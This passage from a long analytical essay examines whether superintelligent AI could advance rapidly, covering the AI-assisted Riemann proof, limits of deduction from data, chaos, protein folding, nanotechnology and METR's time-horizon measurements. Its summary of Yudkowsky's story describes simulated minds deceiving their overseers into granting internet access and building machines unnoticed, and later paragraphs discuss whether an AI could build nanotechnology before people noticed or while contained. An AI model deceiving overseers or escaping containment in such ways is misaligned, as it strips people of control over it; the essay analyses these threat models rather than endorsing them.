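On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to another class of zeta functions. Its Lean code compiles, but it assumes three published theorems as extra axioms. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so people still have to confirm that these three match the published theorems. Until they do, the extension is less well established than the original result.

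Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, submitted a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, on 2 December. Holtz (2026) builds on the work of Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein and derives the hypothesis from an average over inert primes. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) described the note as the piece that everyone had been waiting for. The note makes the structure of the proof much easier to see, but Holtz states that she does not derive one of the arithmetic bounds the argument needs, so readers must still go to the longer versions for it.

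### How widely the proof ranges

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure whether AI proofs draw on more of mathematics than human ones do. He divided about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields and assigned each step of five Lean proofs to one of those fields. Two of the proofs, of the Riemann Hypothesis and of OpenAI's result on fluid flow, came from AI. The other three were human, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

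The Riemann proof ranked first on both of his measures. Its steps covered 12 fields, and when one step used another, the two belonged to different fields 29% of the time.

Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that software generated the whole analysis. The software sorted the steps by the names of the files and the results in them, and did so more roughly for Fermat's Last Theorem and the fluid-flow proof than for the others. The analysis also covers only five proofs. Alpöge suspects that he built "lots of strange suboptimal choices" into the argument, so some of the fields may belong to detours that a shorter proof would avoid. A Lean file also has to prove any background that Mathlib lacks, which a human author would cite. The result fits what mathematicians have been saying about AI proofs, but it can't establish that AI proofs are generally broader.

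Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov by searching far more moves than a person could. But the search needed more judgement than this comparison implies. With only ten plausible choices at each step, a 50-step argument would have 10^50 possible versions, far too many for any computer to try. Someone or something had to select the promising ones, and Alpöge's note suggests that he and Claude both did.

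### A forecast that failed within weeks

According to Zador's paraphrase, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said on a podcast in October that AI still couldn't tackle the Riemann Hypothesis and that solving it would take something beyond current AI. Tao expected people and AI together to make further progress around 2050. Alpöge announced the proof about five weeks after the podcast, so he and Claude had probably already started work on it when Tao spoke.

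Tao was not unusual in this. According to ČT24's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy od AI je správný, věří matematik řešení „svatého grálu“*, mathematicians had expected the problem to remain unsolved for several more decades. Like Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power, the forecast shows that the best-informed people can badly misjudge how close a result is. This gives some support to the idea that AI could take experts by surprise.

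Tao's earlier view has proved more accurate. In March he said that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. From what mathematicians can tell so far, such a connection is roughly what solved it. He was wrong about who could find the connection and when.

### Other AI results of 2026

Before the Riemann proof, OpenAI announced on 8 September that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar questions. The problem is whether a smooth fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's proof shows that the fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force pushes on it. The official problem allows such a force, though many mathematicians care more about the case without one.

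Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge published related results the same day. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that they had built on a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa began. The two groups' near-simultaneous results suggest that the ideas they needed were ready to be combined. OpenAI wrote its whole result in Lean, so anyone can check the steps by computer. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists a further Navier–Stokes result in November, this time without the force.

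In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. Their standing varies widely, and OpenAI warned that those without a Lean proof could contain errors. One of the most important concerns a partial version of the Riemann Hypothesis. The full hypothesis implies that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 1/2. Before this year, mathematicians could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. The 199-page manuscript claims that neither the zeta function nor any Dirichlet L-function has a zero with real part above 7/8.

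*What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, classifies this manuscript as a combination of known methods that leans towards something new. It lists seven borrowed ingredients, including a type of theta function and two versions of the large sieve, a tool for bounding sums. It also labels the Lean proof "agent-generated, unreviewed" and names one piece of bookkeeping as the main point to check.

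Other mathematicians quickly tried to improve on the manuscript. A preprint with a slightly better bound appeared on 8 October, and *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) opens with a long summary of OpenAI's argument and then extends it. Alpöge and Claude's proof then made the bound obsolete for Dirichlet L-functions, because if every relevant zero has real part 1/2, none can have a real part above 7/8. Their proof confirms OpenAI's conclusion for those functions, but not the 199 pages of reasoning behind it.

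Companies seldom publicise the problems their systems failed to solve, so results on fixed sets of problems give a fuller picture than announcements like these. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 open problems associated with Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed more than a thousand. AI systems have solved two of them (about 3%) under its fixed budget. In February, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia solved four on its own in a study of 700 Erdős problems (under 1%). Both rates reflect modest efforts compared with OpenAI's fluid-flow result, which took about 10,000 agents, and the Riemann proof, which took an expert and an internal model six weeks. AI systems might solve many more of the 68 with a larger budget.

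Solutions to Erdős problems also have to be checked for originality, which Lean can't do because its kernel would accept a copied proof. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks the problems, replied that the model had only found published solutions that he hadn't known about.

### Criticism of the Riemann proof

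Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford University, criticised the release of a proof that its author did not fully understand. Alpöge had more or less conceded the point in advance, writing that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" and could not bear to wait any longer. The announcement came in the same week that Anthropic first sold shares on the stock market. Alpöge says the cynical reading of the timing is false.

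Neither fact affects whether the theorem is true, since anyone can rerun the checks. But authors normally take responsibility for explaining their arguments, and here Rubinstein, Holtz and others took on much of the explaining within days.

On the day of the announcement, Alessandro Masullo released his own draft proof, which is less than 1,000 pages long and which he had worked on for twelve years without AI. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that Masullo called the draft incomplete and said Alpöge's news had led him to publish early. Experts are fairly sceptical, although *Riemannova hypotéza vyřešena* (iDNES.cz) reports that some consider it promising and that, if correct, it would prove slightly more than Alpöge and Claude did. The draft is far from precise enough for Lean to check. A person could read the whole draft, but nobody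 can yet say whether it is right, while the 17 million lines that nobody could read were certified within a day.

A broader complaint is that a proof nobody can follow does little for mathematics. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner at Oxford, said he was "super excited" by the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought a correct proof could complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone", but only once people understood it.

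But even an unread proof has some immediate value. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those that need only the versions of the hypothesis now proved became unconditional on 21 November, whether or not anyone understood the proof. The proof also did not stay unread for long, so the complaint was much weaker two weeks after the release than on the day itself. Whether human understanding can keep up more generally remains an open question.

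### Why mathematics suits the argument

Mathematics meets the argument's conditions better than almost any other field. It needs no laboratory, and most of what mathematicians know is available as text. A wrong idea wastes only computing time, and proof-checking software can find the error without a person's help. An AI system can therefore make millions of attempts and keep only those that work.

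Another result from this year shows how little computation checking can take. On 12 August Alpöge and colleagues announced a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows in which every entry is 1 or −1 and any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians had searched for one for decades. A computer can check it by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes well under a second. No comparable test exists for a new drug, which is one reason for caution about Alexandr Wang's inference from this proof to nearly every other field.

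Success in mathematics also brings less power than its prestige suggests. Yates doubts that the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis will change many people's lives or lead to new technology straight away. Most experts already believed the hypothesis, and people had often found ways around the missing proof where it mattered in practice. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to be correct only if the generalised hypothesis was true. That guarantee now holds, but three computer scientists in India had already found a fast test in 2002 that doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

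## How far thinking can replace experiments

A computer can check a proof, but a theory about the physical world has to be tested against measurements. The argument's third premise is that a superintelligence would need so few slow measurements that they would hardly delay it. The best-known argument for this premise is a science-fiction story, which includes a sentence that people have disputed since it was published.

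### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one each second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. Astronomers record the changes as a string of bits, and after seven weeks they have about 4.2 million, which form a grid rather like a picture. Two more grids arrive at ten-year intervals, and scientists spend the time in between working out what the grids mean. They eventually conclude that the grids show objects moving in five-dimensional space.

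These people turn out to live in a computer simulation run by the senders, who are slow, rather dim aliens. The people gradually learn how the aliens think, talk them into granting internet access, read their physics papers and trick them into building machines. This takes half a billion years of human time but three days of alien time, and the aliens never notice.

The people represent a superintelligence and the aliens represent us. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of what he observed. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might rank Newton's theory higher. He says it might even guess general relativity from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

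Observation matters more in the story than its moral suggests. After ten years with the first grid, a planet full of Einsteins still has two rival theories. The first 128 bits of the second grid, about two minutes of data, fit one theory and look nothing like what the other predicts. The third grid then requires a major revision of the successful theory. The people also learn a great deal from the aliens' published experiments before they build anything. Yudkowsky also gives them a speed advantage of about 60 billion to one (half a billion years in three days), compared with ten thousand to one for MIRI's nation of scientists.

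### How much a bit can rule out

Yudkowsky wrote the story partly to answer people who say there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from finite data. He agrees that there is a limit, because each additional bit can, on average, eliminate at most half of the remaining probability.

To see why, suppose that some hypotheses, with a combined probability of *p*, predict that the next bit will be 1, and the rest predict 0. A 1 turns up with probability *p* and eliminates the hypotheses that predicted 0, which have a combined probability of 1 − *p*. A 0 turns up with probability 1 − *p* and eliminates the others, which have a combined probability of *p*. The average probability eliminated is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at one half, when *p* is one half. A single bit can occasionally eliminate much more. If *p* is 1%, a 1 eliminates 99% of the probability, but this happens so rarely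 that the average is only about 2%.

This limit allows a lot to be learned from little data. Twenty ideal bits would reduce a million equally likely hypotheses to one, and a single uncompressed frame from a basic webcam (640 × 480 pixels at 24 bits each) contains 7.4 million bits. Yudkowsky compares human reasoning with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express. Each hypothesis starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit in its program. A theory that takes 1,000 bits more to state than its rival therefore starts with a weight 2^1,000 times smaller, but 1,000 ideal bits of evidence in its favour would make the weights equal. The method can't be run because it needs infinite computing power. Yudkowsky uses it only to show how far people are from the limit.

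Few of the bits in a real picture are ideal, though. Neighbouring pixels mostly repeat one another, and a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Yudkowsky mentions both conditions. So we can't tell from the file's size whether an AI could learn about gravity from it.

### What three frames show

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, who has a doctorate in computational physics, examined the claim in 2023 and agreed that the first few frames would reveal a great deal. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, an AI could work out that it was a solid object in three-dimensional space. Two frames give the apple's speed, and a third shows that it is speeding up. Further frames of the same fall add less and less. More pixels don't necessarily help either, since an expensive camera with its lens cap on records no more than a toy one.

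In Newton's theory, all masses attract one another, but a video of falling apples doesn't show this. If two 100-gram apples were half a metre apart, their attraction would move each about a millionth of a millimetre towards the other in ten seconds, and even a slight draught would move them much further. In the video, both apples accelerate in the same direction and not towards each other, which would look like evidence against Newton to an observer who knew nothing of the Earth. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in 1798, he needed balls of about 160 kg and a delicate balance shielded from moving air. titotal argues that nobody could do such an experiment by accident.

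Simpler explanations could also account for what the webcam records. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Neither explanation requires a huge unseen mass below the picture.

General relativity is further out of reach. Near the Earth's surface, its corrections to Newton's theory are about one part in a billion. An apple dropped from rest falls about two centimetres in three frames, so the correction would be smaller than an atom. The evidence had to come from astronomy. Mercury's orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain. The Sun also bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree, an effect astronomers first measured during an eclipse in 1919.

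titotal illustrated the post with a picture of an apple and another of some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics. The software behind them contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's, so an AI that deduced either from the pictures would have been wrong about the world it was looking at.

### Having a hypothesis and knowing that it is true

A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that general relativity only seems complicated because people find curved geometry hard. A mind that had explored all of mathematics might find the theory almost as natural as Newton's. Einstein's route to it began in 1907 with the thought that a person in free fall feels no weight, which is closely related to titotal's point that a spaceship's acceleration can pass for gravity. But Einstein already had Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism and good evidence about the speed of light, neither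 of which a video of an apple provides.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence under Einstein ÷ chance of the evidence under Newton).

Both theories predict the same three frames, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. Yudkowsky claims that general relativity would be on the list of hypotheses. titotal shows that the frames could not move it up the list, but admits that this is no objection to a weaker reading of Yudkowsky's sentence. Both can be right, but the argument about sudden power depends on the stronger claim that the frames could move the correct theory up the list, because a machine built on the wrong hypothesis usually fails.

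Satellite navigation shows that having the right hypothesis can make an experiment quick and cheap without removing the need for it. General and special relativity make clocks on GPS satellites run fast by about 38 microseconds a day, which would add errors of roughly 11 km a day if uncorrected. Before an early test satellite launched in 1977, some of the people involved doubted that the effect was real, so the engineers built in a correction that they could switch on later. They let the clock run uncorrected for about twenty days, found that it gained almost exactly as much time as Einstein's theory predicted, and switched the correction on.

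titotal accepts that an AI could have found the laws of physics much faster than people did if it had the same experimental results. A real AI would have those results, because they are on the internet. The premise about experiments therefore depends on measurements that nobody has made yet, and on how many of them a new technology would need.

### Finding laws in invented worlds

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has tested whether language models can choose experiments. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five simulated worlds, covering physics, chemistry, genetics, ecology, and cause and effect. Each has about five laws unlike those on Earth, so a model can't simply remember them. A group of AI agents proposes hypotheses, picks an experiment, runs it on simulated instruments and repeats this for up to 24 hours.

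GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the world of cause and effect, Gemini found every law and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five laws in any of the physics, genetics and ecology worlds. Scores had risen a great deal in the six months before the test in June, and developers have released stronger models since.

ARIA counted the best of three attempts and did not penalize wrong laws. An agent that submitted three true laws and ten false ones would score the same as one that submitted only the three true ones. The test is therefore better at measuring whether an agent can propose true laws than whether it can tell which of its proposals are true. The experiments also ran at computer speed, so the results don't show how long the same reasoning would take in a laboratory where cells need days to grow.

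### Errors that keep doubling

Some things are unpredictable even for someone who knows all the relevant laws. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every *T* seconds, a forecast stays useful for

*t* = *T* × log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ starting error).

If an error doubles every second, for example, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten seconds. A forecast that had to be accurate to within a metre would last 33 seconds if the starting error were the size of an atom.

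Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that chaos puts a low limit on how well some tasks can be done. Weather forecasts become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Better instruments and computers can extend that period, but no intelligence could reduce the error in the initial measurements below a minimum set by quantum physics. A superintelligence might still predict the statistics of a chaotic system, as climate scientists do, though in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos in the brain makes parts of human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make people harder to manipulate.

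Several readers replied that intelligence is mainly useful for getting results, which seldom requires a long forecast. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. People cope with weather by building roofs, and someone with a very capable AI would ask it for a plan that works in any weather. Confidence tricksters likewise manipulate their victims without predicting their every thought.

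Chaos can even make a system easier to steer, because a small push now has a large effect later. In the 1980s NASA used small engine burns and repeated passes of the Moon to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet it had not been built to reach. But the controllers had to keep measuring its position and correcting its course. Steering gets around the limit on prediction by replacing one long forecast with many short ones. Each forecast needs fresh data from the system, so steering can't go faster than the system itself changes.

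### Calculations that are too large

Chemistry has a different problem, because its governing equation is known. Erwin Schrödinger published it in 1926, and an exact solution would in principle predict how almost any material behaves. But electrons affect one another, so an exact description has to cover every possible arrangement of all of them at once.

Suppose a computer represents space as a grid with 10 points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all. Describing one electron takes 1,000 numbers, describing two takes a million, and describing *N* takes 10^(3*N*). The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. Describing those takes 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

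Chemists use approximations instead. The most popular, density functional theory, uses the overall density of electrons rather than every possible arrangement of them. In its standard form, the computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so a system ten times as large takes about a thousand times as long. The error varies from one material to another, and often the only way to find its size is to make the material and measure it. A superintelligence would probably find better approximations, and quantum computers may help with some of these problems, but nobody knows how accurate a fast method could become.

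*10 quick takes about AGI*, a LessWrong post, argues that results of this kind are weak evidence about what an AI could do. A problem can be intractable in general but easy in most of the cases that matter, or an engineer may find a way to avoid it. For example, chip designers make each switch either fully on or fully off, so small imperfections don't build up as a signal passes through millions of switches. People choose designs like this because their behavior is predictable. According to one comment under the post, a superintelligence may still need further trials and feedback, but far fewer attempts than people would.

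Chip design also shows how much testing can still be needed after simulation. Engineers simulate chips more thoroughly than almost anything else they make, but in a 2024 industry survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group, only about one project in seven produced a chip that worked properly the first time it was manufactured. Most needed at least one more round of manufacturing, which usually takes months.

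### Protein structure as a test case

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Predicting the shape from the chain was a major unsolved problem in biology when Yudkowsky wrote "That Alien Message", a story in which people solve the aliens' version of the problem. He later recalled that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict protein shapes without planet-sized computers.

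In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. The critics' argument had seemed good, because computer scientists proved in the 1990s that simplified versions of the folding problem are NP-hard, which means that there is probably no fast method that works for every possible chain. But AlphaFold 2 didn't have to handle every possible chain, because evolution had favoured proteins that fold reliably. This is the kind of workaround that *10 quick takes about AGI* refers to.

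Yudkowsky was right that AI would solve the protein-folding problem without a planet-sized computer. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 known structures rather than deducing the shapes from physics. The structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven. Biologists had often spent months or years determining a single one. At a commonly quoted cost of $100,000 each, all 170,000 would have cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold also compares a protein with related ones from other species, which requires huge databases of genetic sequences. Simulating the physics directly has worked on a much smaller scale. In 2011 a team in New York used a specially built supercomputer to simulate the folding of twelve small proteins.

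Old experiments can replace new ones when there are enough of them, recorded consistently. This supports the argument, because an AI could use those results without repeating the experiments, but only in fields that have such an archive. Few do, and even AlphaFold is less reliable where the archive has little data, for example on how proteins move or how a small mutation affects them.

Protein design gives an idea of how many experiments are still needed. In 2023 Joseph Watson, David Baker and colleagues used an AI system to design proteins that would attach to chosen targets, and 19% of the designs they tested worked. They estimated that older methods had succeeded about a hundredth as often. If each design independently has a 19% chance of working, a laboratory that tests twenty at once has a 98.5% chance of at least one success. The laboratory still has to run an experiment, but one round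 may be enough.

The speed of progress depends more on the number of successive rounds of experiments than on the total number of experiments. A well-funded project can run a thousand tests at once, but not if the design of each test depends on the result of the last.

### Molecular nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's scenarios end with machines that build things molecule by molecule, an idea the engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized in 1986. People often confuse the question of whether such machines are possible with the question of whether anyone could get them right without years of testing.

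Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued about the first question in print in 2003. Smalley thought chemistry was too intricate for a machine to place atoms one by one, because the atoms of the machine's own tools would get in the way and stick to the atoms being placed. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such tools, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build other molecules. Smalley answered that cells can make only biological materials, and only under the conditions life requires. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the subject in 2006, concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems could eventually do, and recommended experiments.

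Cells prove that some molecular machinery is possible, but not that the much more powerful kind in Yudkowsky's scenarios is. It is harder still for his side to show that an AI could build such machinery without trial and error. In "That Alien Message", each generation of tiny machines builds the next. If there were five such stages, each with a 50% chance of working the first time, the chance that all five would work is about 3%. At 90% each, it would be 59%. The plan therefore needs either extremely accurate predictions or the chance to retry stages that fail.

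Replies in the discussion under *10 quick takes about AGI* rely on the second option. One is that nanotechnology might need some trial and error, but the trials could be quick or cheap. Another is that an AI would be limited to a single attempt only if someone had already contained it. These are reasonable answers to people who think it is enough to show that the first attempt would fail. But they give up the most dramatic form of the story, because repeated trials need equipment and time, and give people more chances to notice. How much time depends on facts about the machines that no one knows, so confident estimates on either side are hard to justify.

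### Thinkism

Kelly uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that enough thought would solve almost any problem. His main example is medicine. To find out whether a treatment slows ageing, someone has to give it to people and wait, and an AI couldn't learn in full how the human body works, however much it read. He similarly doesn't believe an AI could perfect nuclear fusion in a day by studying past experiments.

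This argument is a convincing reply to the claim that experiments are unnecessary, but a weaker reply to the claim that only a few are needed. Swanson's work on fish oil and magnesium shows that people overlook useful results in old papers, and researchers often repeat experiments or design them badly, so a better thinker would need fewer new experiments.

Dario Amodei set out a middle position in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks what limits the benefit of extra intelligence, as an economist might ask what limits the benefit of extra workers on a farm. He lists five things:

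- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals take time to grow
- missing data, which no cleverness can replace
- complexity, including chaos
- constraints from people, such as laws and the need for volunteers in clinical trials
- the laws of physics

Amodei thinks these limits would be the main constraint at first, but that an intelligent system would gradually find ways around most of them, though not around the laws of physics. For instance, it could invent laboratory methods that replace tests on animals. He guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal speed.

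Suppose a new drug needs four years of thinking and six years of tests. If an AI did all the thinking in an instant, the drug would still take six years, and progress would be only 1.7 times as fast. To make progress ten times as fast, as Amodei estimates, the AI would also have to cut the tests from six years to one. It might do so by choosing better drugs, so that fewer fail, or by finding early signs that a treatment works. Amodei's estimate therefore already assumes that AI gets much better at experiments, and it is still a thousandth of the speed at which MIRI's scientists think.

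Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between improving AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people to adopt those products. They expect the last two to take decades, as they did with electricity. Self-driving cars are one of their examples. A company can't let an unsafe car drive a million miles to learn from its mistakes, so it has to expand gradually.

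This argument is strong for hospitals and other places where a mistake can kill someone and the public has a say. It applies less well to a single project that needs only a few capabilities and is run without regard for safety or permission. A superintelligence could use a new technology before the whole economy had adopted it.

### Know-how and plumbing

Alexandr Wang conceded part of this in his reaction to the Riemann proof, listing know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation as things models still lack. Exame's *Claude resolveu um grande desafio matemático* (2026) adds access to data.

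Wang's evidence comes from programming. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model began to get nearly everything right on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. Wang says its hardest questions demand more raw intelligence than everyday engineering. In his view, researchers then spent two years closing other gaps before AI nearly solved coding, Business Today reports. He wrote that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*.

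If he is right, AI took about two years to go from being clever enough for programming to being able to do the job, even though a computer can test most programming work within seconds and examples are plentiful. This gives little reason to expect a shorter gap in biology or weapons research, where he also predicts massive acceleration. He could answer that today's models would help to close the gap themselves, much better than o3 could.

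Know-how is a particular problem for an AI that learns by reading. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone; they needed to visit or talk to someone who had already built one.

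Language models also seem to struggle when they have to work out a research procedure themselves. Turing Post describes a 2026 benchmark called ASI-Bench, which gives models 60 research projects from eleven sciences with varying amounts of help. Scores fell sharply without a written procedure, even when the models were given the name of the method. Much of their apparent scientific skill may therefore come from following instructions that a person worked out.

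Good instructions are also not enough for someone who has never done the work. In a randomised trial published in 2026, Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to carry out a series of laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025 and the rest had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence, too few to show which kind of help was better. But nearly everyone in both groups failed, including those who could get expert advice from AI at any hour. An AI that could hire experienced technicians or control reliable robots would avoid much of this difficulty.

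Wang also said that many physicists would call the atomic bomb "a homework problem" next to the Riemann Hypothesis, but this comparison doesn't help his argument, because designing the bomb took only a small share of the Manhattan Project's money. The project cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. About 4% went to Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bomb, and more than 80% went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the uranium and plutonium.

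## How fast measured capability has risen

Wang judged the pace of AI progress from two milestones, a mathematics competition and everyday programming. Researchers have tried to measure it more systematically. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a chart that the Berkeley non-profit METR updates with new models, estimates how long a task each model can complete. Epoch AI combines nearly 40 tests into a single index. Both show progress speeding up around 2024, but neither shows the runaway growth of an intelligence explosion.

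### How METR builds a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR estimates it in four steps:

1. It assembles tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.) Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
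3. It runs the model six times on each task.
4. It fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic. If the 50% horizon is *h*, the model's odds of completing a task that takes a person time *t* are

odds = (*h* ÷ *t*)^*β*,

where *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In the paper that introduced the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which makes *β* about 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

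The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be wider. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original tasks, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar, since unreliability is the main weakness of these systems, and points out that the tasks are all software. METR replies that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

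The name also misleads people about how long a model works and how reliable it is. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a model with a two-hour horizon may work for much less than two hours. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

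### From four minutes to at least 16 hours

METR (2026) published a new set of horizons in January 2026, using more long tasks and different testing software. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake. The correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so values from before and after it are not quite comparable. Most of the corrected values below are rounded figures from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

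| Model | Date | 50% horizon, January 2026 | 50% horizon, after the March correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | about 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
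| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |

The last two values are much less certain than the others. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To locate a model's limit, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had actual human times for only five.

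A simplified example shows how poorly such a suite distinguishes long horizons. If all 31 tasks took people eight hours and *β* were still 0.86, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 20 of them on average, and a model with a 32-hour horizon about 24. Luck in the choice of tasks could easily account for that difference, which is why METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks leave more room to measure the 80% horizon, which was about four hours for Mythos Preview, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

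METR has since added much longer tasks, and its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also covers more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review account, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

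### Why the doubling time depends on the period

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of METR's original paper, reports that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 analysis gives doubling times of 196 days for the full series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The full-series trend is less steep because it includes the slower early years. But the trend since 2024 is based on the fewest models, so one unusual result changes it more.

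Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. If a 12-hour horizon doubled every 196 days, it would reach about 160 hours, or four working weeks, in two years. If it doubled every 89 days, it would reach about 3,500 hours, or nearly two working years, in the same period.

The results also depend on which tasks METR uses. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite and 3 hours 34 minutes on the new one. When METR changed suites, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, so some of the apparent speed-up came from the change in tasks.

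The same proportional increase in task length may also not always bring the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose roughly as METR had assumed. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

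This makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 less impressive, but it doesn't explain the progress that followed. The time horizon rose 18-fold in 14 months, from 40 minutes for o1 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and all of that increase was above the easy stretch. That is a doubling about every 100 days, or between 64 and 147 days using the ends of METR's interval for Opus 4.6. Even a doubling every 147 days is faster than the average since 2019.

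### Tests and ordinary work

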